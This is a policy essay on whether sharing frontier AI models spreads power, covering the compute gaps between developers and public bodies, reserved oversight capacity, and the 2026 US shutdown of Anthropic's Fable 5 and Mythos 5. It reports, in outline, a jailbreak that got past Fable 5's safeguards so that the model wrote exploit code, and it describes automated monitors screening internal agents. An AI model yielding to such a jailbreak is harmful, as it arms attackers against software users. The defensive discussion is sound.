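Later work treats extra inference as a partial substitute for a better model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. Extra inference costs far less than training a frontier model, so someone with an older model and many chips might do better than someone with the newest model and few chips.

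Goemans and colleagues also describe "asset gain", the capability a model gains when its user has things the developer lacks, such as classified data or military hardware. A defence ministry has such assets and a court doesn't, so the two would be unequal even with the same model and number of chips.

Developers increasingly test what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A sharing law could use the same test to measure what an oversight office could find out in a month with the chips it has.

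### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about 615,000.

Public machines are much smaller. El Capitan, which the US government uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448, and Venado, the Los Alamos machine that ran OpenAI's o3, has 2,560. Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s for its AI researchers in 2024. If each holder used all its chips to run the same model, OpenAI's advantage would be roughly as follows.

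| Compared with | OpenAI's advantage in chips | In output, exponent 0.5 | In output, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| SpaceXAI | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| El Capitan | 39 times | 6 times | 13 times |
| Isambard-AI | 320 times | 18 times | 57 times |
| Venado | 680 times | 26 times | 96 times |
| Princeton's cluster | 5,800 times | 76 times | 430 times |

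Sharing a model among the leading developers would thus come fairly close to equalising them, but sharing it with a university would not bring the university close to their level. In practice, no owner can use all its chips this way. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development and the other half to serve around a billion users, and scientists already compete for time on the public machines.

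The developers' lead over public bodies is probably growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and reports that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second at 946 megawatts. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These are estimates, and about one in five may be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

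Developers already run many copies of their models for themselves. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. By comparison, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, has roughly 3,500 employees.

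The five best-resourced frontier developers probably controlled less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, though their share was rising. In an illustrative projection, two companies that start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the world total reach about 80% within five years.

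Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. A public agency could rent it too, but largely from the same companies.

A developer that had to publish its best model's weights would lose exclusive control, but much of its advantage might pass to whoever had the most chips. Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If OpenAI had to publish its best model, Google could in principle run nearly three times as many copies as OpenAI could.

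### When a smaller force is enough

An oversight office only has to find what is wrong with a developer's code, and checking work often takes less effort than doing it. Astra worked for 15 hours to disprove one of the Erdős problems, but a program can check the result without a mathematician's help. Random sampling also takes little effort. If 1% of a developer's records showed a violation, an office that examined 300 records at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the developer had 10,000 records or a billion.

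Anthropic mostly uses automated systems to supervise its own agents, so people see only about 50 cases a week. One system screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Sampling works for patterns of behaviour but not for a single decisive act, because an office that examines 1% of the records has a 1% chance of seeing the one that matters. Some work also takes a lot of effort to check. When an OpenAI model resolved another well-known Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages long, but the computer-checkable version took 1.2 million lines of code. A law could make the developer do that extra work, for instance by requiring it to keep its records in a form that a small office can search.

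A public agency can afford a useful team of agents. In an Anthropic demonstration described by The Next Web, nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At that hourly rate, running 300 agents around the clock would cost about $59 million a year, roughly 7% of the Government Accountability Office's budget. Matching Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost about $5.9 billion a year, seven times the office's entire budget.

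Defending a network takes more effort than auditing one, because checking a sample of it isn't enough. If a system had 20 serious flaws and the defenders had a 90% chance of finding each, they would find all 20 only 12% of the time. But defenders who use the same software can divide the work.

Falling prices also help smaller holders. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. An office that can't afford to search its network for a certain kind of flaw this year may be able to next year.

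Lower prices help less in a contest, because the developer benefits from them too. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so an office with a fixed budget could increase its computing about 1.3-fold each year, while OpenAI's has been quadrupling annually. At those rates, a 100-fold gap would grow to about 300-fold after one year and 950-fold after two. But in 2026, Epoch AI saw the hourly price of renting a chip rise by about 30%.

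Some tasks gain little from more computing. Ord expects the largest gains in work that needs methodical reasoning, takes people a long time or has answers that can be checked objectively. Deciding whether a minister is lying fits none of these very well. Astra solved one Erdős problem in all six attempts, so five of them added nothing. More computing also doesn't speed up votes, court hearings or laboratory cultures. Persuasion could gain a little or a lot, since writing one good speech needs few copies of a model but holding private conversations with ten million voters needs many.

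### Reserved capacity, public computers and caps

A law could make each developer reserve part of its computing power for overseers. One per cent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 would have been about 17,000 H100-equivalents, three times the size of Isambard-AI. Unlike a fixed budget, the reserve would grow with the company. But a 1% reserve would still leave the developer with 99 times as much computing power as the overseers, and about ten times their output if output grows with the square root of computing power. Reserving 10% would cut the developer's output advantage to three times.

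The reserve would be expensive. One per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is $500 million. For comparison, Anthropic said publicly that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. A developer that hosted the reserve could also watch what the overseers were investigating, or slow them down. It would be safer for a cloud company, preferably one without a large stake in the developer, to provide the capacity under a separate contract.

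Public computing facilities would give overseers and researchers more independence. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier models. Companies often give universities free cloud computing, but that can leave researchers dependent on the firms they evaluate. Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing to test claims, identify risks and develop alternatives, but doesn't claim they are entitled to an unlimited amount.

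Governments have started to build such facilities. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, which might have the computing power of 250,000 H100s. That would be about a seventh of what OpenAI was using two months later, so governments can narrow the gap considerably if they are willing to pay.

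A public data centre would need continued spending to keep up with the largest private ones. The record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a public data centre that matched the largest private one when it opened would be about one thirty-fifth of the size of the largest three years later. It could also run only open-weight models unless developers had to share the weights of their other models. If they did have to share them, the public data centre would be another site to protect from theft.

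Capping the developer's own use would also narrow the gap with outsiders. If Anthropic could run only 3,000 internal agents instead of 30,000, their output would fall to about a third, assuming output grows with the square root of the number of agents. The cap would have to limit computing power rather than the number of agents, because 3,000 agents that each reasoned ten times as long would use as much computing power as 30,000. Alternatively, a rule could bar a developer from using more computing power on a model internally than it offered to outsiders for that model. Inspectors could enforce either rule with the records of computing use that they would need anyway to look for undeclared models. But a cap would slow safety research along with other work unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would give developers a reason to label more of their work as safety research.

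### Guarantees built into chips

A country can limit its own developers, but it may refuse to if a rival country won't do the same. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that could let their owners prove to other countries how they are using them, and discuss several ways to keep one state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the size of models, or the data or computing power used to train them. They could also cap models' scores on capability tests, share leading models, give each other a veto over new training runs, or do all frontier development in a joint project.

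Most of these would leave a state with more chips at an advantage. Under a cap on training, it could run more AI researchers and find better algorithms, which would make its models stronger within the same limits. If the cap applied to capability instead, it could still use equally good models more widely. A cap on each country's total data-centre computing power is the proposal that deals most directly with unequal inference. Aarne and Petrie think countries could enforce it by tracking chips from the factory, without any special hardware.

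Special chips would be more useful for sharing models than for forcing states to share them. A state could run another state's model privately on its own chips, but couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the state that supplied the model couldn't take it back. To enforce sharing, the chips might refuse to run a new model until other states have it. Aarne and Petrie say this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, so they expect states to rely mostly on political pressure.

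A veto could work by letting each group of states switch off much of the others' AI computing power. The groups wouldn't be expected to use it often, but the threat would give a trailing state some leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology.

Aarne and Petrie call these guarantees "relatively radical, speculative ideas", and concede that even equal AI capabilities wouldn't rule out other dangerous shifts in power. They also expect leading states to resist giving up so large an advantage. Such states would much rather promise not to threaten anyone's security, for instance by not building defences that would make another country's nuclear weapons useless. But nobody can list in advance every technology that might do this. By the time a new one appeared, the trailing state might be too far behind to demand anything, so it has good reason to press for limits on computing power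 while it can still bargain.

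## Whether governments as recipients or gatekeepers disperse power

Some governments can afford the computing power that a university or a small audit office lacks, which is one reason most sharing proposals name governments first. But a government also has an army, a police force and the power to stop a company from serving its customers. If it has access to a developer's best model, it can check the developer's power, or the two can end up sharing a capability nobody else has. In 2026 the US government both received the strongest models and decided who else could use them.

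### From voluntary review to a ban

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to some 40 organisations in April 2026, it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk and telling agencies to phase out its products. Even so, officials were preparing in April to give major federal agencies a version of Mythos, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

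On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's main electronic spying agency, in charge of deciding how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified. Developers could volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and to choose those partners together with officials. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The section on voluntary review expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases.

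A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The rule covered its own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' nationality in real time. The company switched off both models for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend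 access to Fable 5* (2026).

Two weeks later Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

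On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman suggested in his memo that officials were approving each customer, but OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government which partners were participating, so officials may have seen the list without approving it. They cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to other partners at home and abroad. Officials therefore still influenced who received the model after the legal requirement had ended.

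According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), verified security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 for cyber defence on Amazon's government cloud by 30 November. In September the company was also planning to offer Mythos on classified networks. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that Anthropic's head of public-sector work wants the whole Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to have the company's tools. Foreign institutions have found it much harder to get access.

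### The government's reasons

Lutnick's June letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He doesn't seem to have given evidence for this. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says that Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) mentions reports that officials feared a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos 5. If the group did have access, that was a good reason to act within hours.

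The immediate trigger was weaker. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified some software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. These were Anthropic's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

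David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, defended the order by saying that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the administration wanted Fable back on sale as soon as the company fixed it. The jailbreak doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the model with fewer safeguards. The fear of foreign spies explains that better, though nationality is a crude test for spying. The order restricted a French engineer at Anthropic but not an American who wanted to sell access to China.

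The government acted as a check on the developer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for their tests. Customers could hardly have obtained all this in 18 days. But the public has not seen the evidence needed to judge whether the danger justified shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users.

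### A licence in all but name

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, objects to the power the president gained in the process. No statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, yet OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked, two weeks after they had forced Anthropic's models offline. The think tank infers that OpenAI acted partly out of fear. It can't prove this, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product and wouldn't have needed an explicit threat to be afraid.

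In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the executive order called for, and declined to publish it. The terms of the settlement with Anthropic are also unclear. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the exact commitments are undisclosed, and that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for a new ban and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

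The legal basis is doubtful too. Export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border or pass to a foreigner. Fable's weights stayed on servers while people abroad sent it questions, and experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover such remote access. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to extend the controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Reddie adds that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions, since nobody can contain a published file. The government therefore claimed more power over a model whose developer filtered its use than over one that anybody could download.

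A place on a list of trusted organisations can be valuable. A bank with Mythos can find vulnerabilities in its systems sooner than a competitor without it. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one shortly before an election. Nobody has reported such favouritism, but outsiders might never learn of it under an unpublished framework. John Coleman, a lawyer at a free-speech organisation, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked". Altman did not object to thorough safety testing but wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

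Before June, however, Anthropic chose the customers, and it was no more accountable than the government to the organisations it left out. Many organisations on the government's list already belonged to the company's Project Glasswing. In practice, the government became a second gatekeeper for a largely private list and set no public rules.

### What allies learned from the shutdown

Some foreign officials suspected economic nationalism, since the order sorted people by nationality and Americans got Mythos 5 back first. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received the model only in September, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that it would. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but neither ENISA nor the UK AI Security Institute got it. The institute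 had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a report that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

The evidence for protectionism is thin. A protectionist government would be unlikely to choose a measure that took an American company's best product away from its American customers, or to lift it for everyone less than three weeks later. Nobody has explained publicly why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, and the decision may have been the company's own. OpenAI let the same institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

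Whatever the motive, allies now know that one letter from Washington can end their access in an evening. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States wouldn't use this leverage. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Contracts offered customers little protection. AI companies' standard terms often excuse the supplier from providing the service when a government forbids it, while the customer usually still has to pay (Solicitors Journal, 2026).

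An allied government could ask for guaranteed access for its cyber defenders, such as through a treaty or a standing licence that an emergency order couldn't suspend. This is the fastest way to get the best model, but the United States could still break its promise. An ally that depended on Mythos to protect its hospitals might hesitate to oppose Washington over trade. If the ally had a copy of the weights on its own computers, like the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, the United States couldn't cut off its access to that version. The ally would still depend on the Americans for the next version, and would have to protect its copy from thieves.

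Domestic capacity would give an ally more independence. Britain has set up a fund to invest in its own AI companies. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand data centres in the EU and steer public buyers towards European cloud providers. A successful European developer would spread power between countries, since the US government couldn't switch off its models. But it might concentrate power within Europe, because a government that financed its country's only frontier developer and bought much of its output could have more control over it than the US government has over Anthropic. Solicitors Journal doubts that the EU can create a thriving AI industry through legislation this late.

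Several allies could instead build models together. Nuclear history suggests that the details of such a project matter greatly. Britain worked with the United States on the atomic bomb during the Second World War under the Quebec Agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that largely ended the cooperation. Few members of Congress had heard of the agreement, because the two governments had kept it secret. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

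Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, has been more durable. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it under a treaty signed in 1970. Each country now has a plant on its own soil, and their joint committee decides by unanimous vote, so no member can simply shut the others out. But A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the project, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in building its nuclear weapons. An allied AI project on the same lines would put a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it in every member country. This would spread power more reliably than a shared account on an American server, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

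### Which part of the government has the model

A law that simply required developers to share with "the government" would in practice give their models to the executive. The June order does this, with the NSA setting the threshold and several departments running the framework. The federal cybersecurity agency is also supposed to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. State governments don't answer to the president, so this would spread some of the benefit. But the order makes no provision for Congress, its auditors or the courts to use the models.

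During the 30 days of early access, the developer and the executive could be the only ones with a new model. Models have recently gained only about 1.2 points a month on Epoch AI's index, but a month is long enough for a model like Mythos to find many software flaws. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep some flaws secret. It reportedly used a Windows flaw for about five years before warning Microsoft in 2017, after someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Attackers later used the tool to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed Microsoft's fix. The June order refers to limits on how the government may use models it receives early, but leaves officials and developers to work out those limits.

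Developers can also be a check on the government. Anthropic lost government business when it refused to help with domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it could refuse because it controlled its models. If the law guaranteed the defence ministry a copy without safeguards, the company could no longer withhold its models from those uses. People who want sharing as a protection against coups have reason to be wary of a duty that benefits only the branch of government that controls the military.

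Congress was an outsider throughout the June dispute. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve sets of questions, which no one was obliged to answer (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked, among other things, what the factual basis for the order was, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who in the administration could restore access.

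If congressional auditors had been able to use Fable 5, they could have settled part of the dispute themselves. With Amazon's report, the model and a few of its competitors, they could have checked in days whether the flaws really were within reach of weaker models. But they would have needed the government's intelligence to determine whether a China-linked group had got into Mythos 5. A legislature with access to the model but no right to see the evidence behind an order could check only part of the executive's case.

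Other institutions need different kinds of access. Auditors need access all year because they have to know what a model can do before a dispute begins. A judge may need it for only one case, and could appoint an independent expert to run tests and report in private. Hosted access would be enough for most of these purposes, so more branches of government could be involved without making more copies of the weights.

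Access for the political opposition is harder to arrange, because the people who run the government have the least interest in it. American presidential candidates have received intelligence briefings since 1952, but only by custom, and a president could refuse to provide them. A law could require that any model given to the governing party's political staff for planning campaigns also go to the other parties on the same day and terms. Nobody would then have to judge which party deserved trust. When one party controls both the executive and the legislature, the minority also needs a way to start an investigation without the majority's consent. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. A law could give a similar share of a legislature the right to order tests of a frontier model.

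### Rules for a duty to share

Both sides of the June dispute could accept some government power to stop a release. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided it discloses the restriction and courts can review it.

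The statute should specify what capabilities a model must have before officials may restrict it, and require them to compare it with models already on the market. That comparison was central to the argument over Fable. Officials might still restrict a model for another reason, such as evidence of foreign spying, but they would have to disclose that reason to somebody outside the executive. The agency that decides who gets a model should not be one that wants it for its own spying.

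An appeal would have to be quick, because the controls ended after 18 days, when an ordinary lawsuit would have barely started. Congress would also have to create the right to appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick used, exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A restriction could take effect at once, and a judge could examine the evidence within a week, in private if it was classified.

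The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction. This check would be weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both houses. It would be better for restrictions to expire after, say, 30 days unless Congress extended them. The president would then have to persuade Congress to keep a restriction in place. The law would also have to stop officials from reissuing an expired order on the same evidence.

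Some secrecy about trusted organisations is reasonable, since a full list might show attackers which water companies didn't have Mythos. The government could still publish the criteria, the number of applicants and refusals, and how long decisions took. It could also give reasons to the organisations it turned down and let a bipartisan committee see the names.

The law should name several recipients, so that the executive can't choose its own overseers, and should protect their access from the executive's orders. If a congressional office had been using Mythos 5 through Anthropic's service in June, it would have lost the model along with everyone else, because of an order from the department it might have been investigating. An exemption in the law might have kept the office connected, if Anthropic had set up a separate service for it beforehand. A copy of the weights on a computer that Congress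 controlled would have been even safer from interference.
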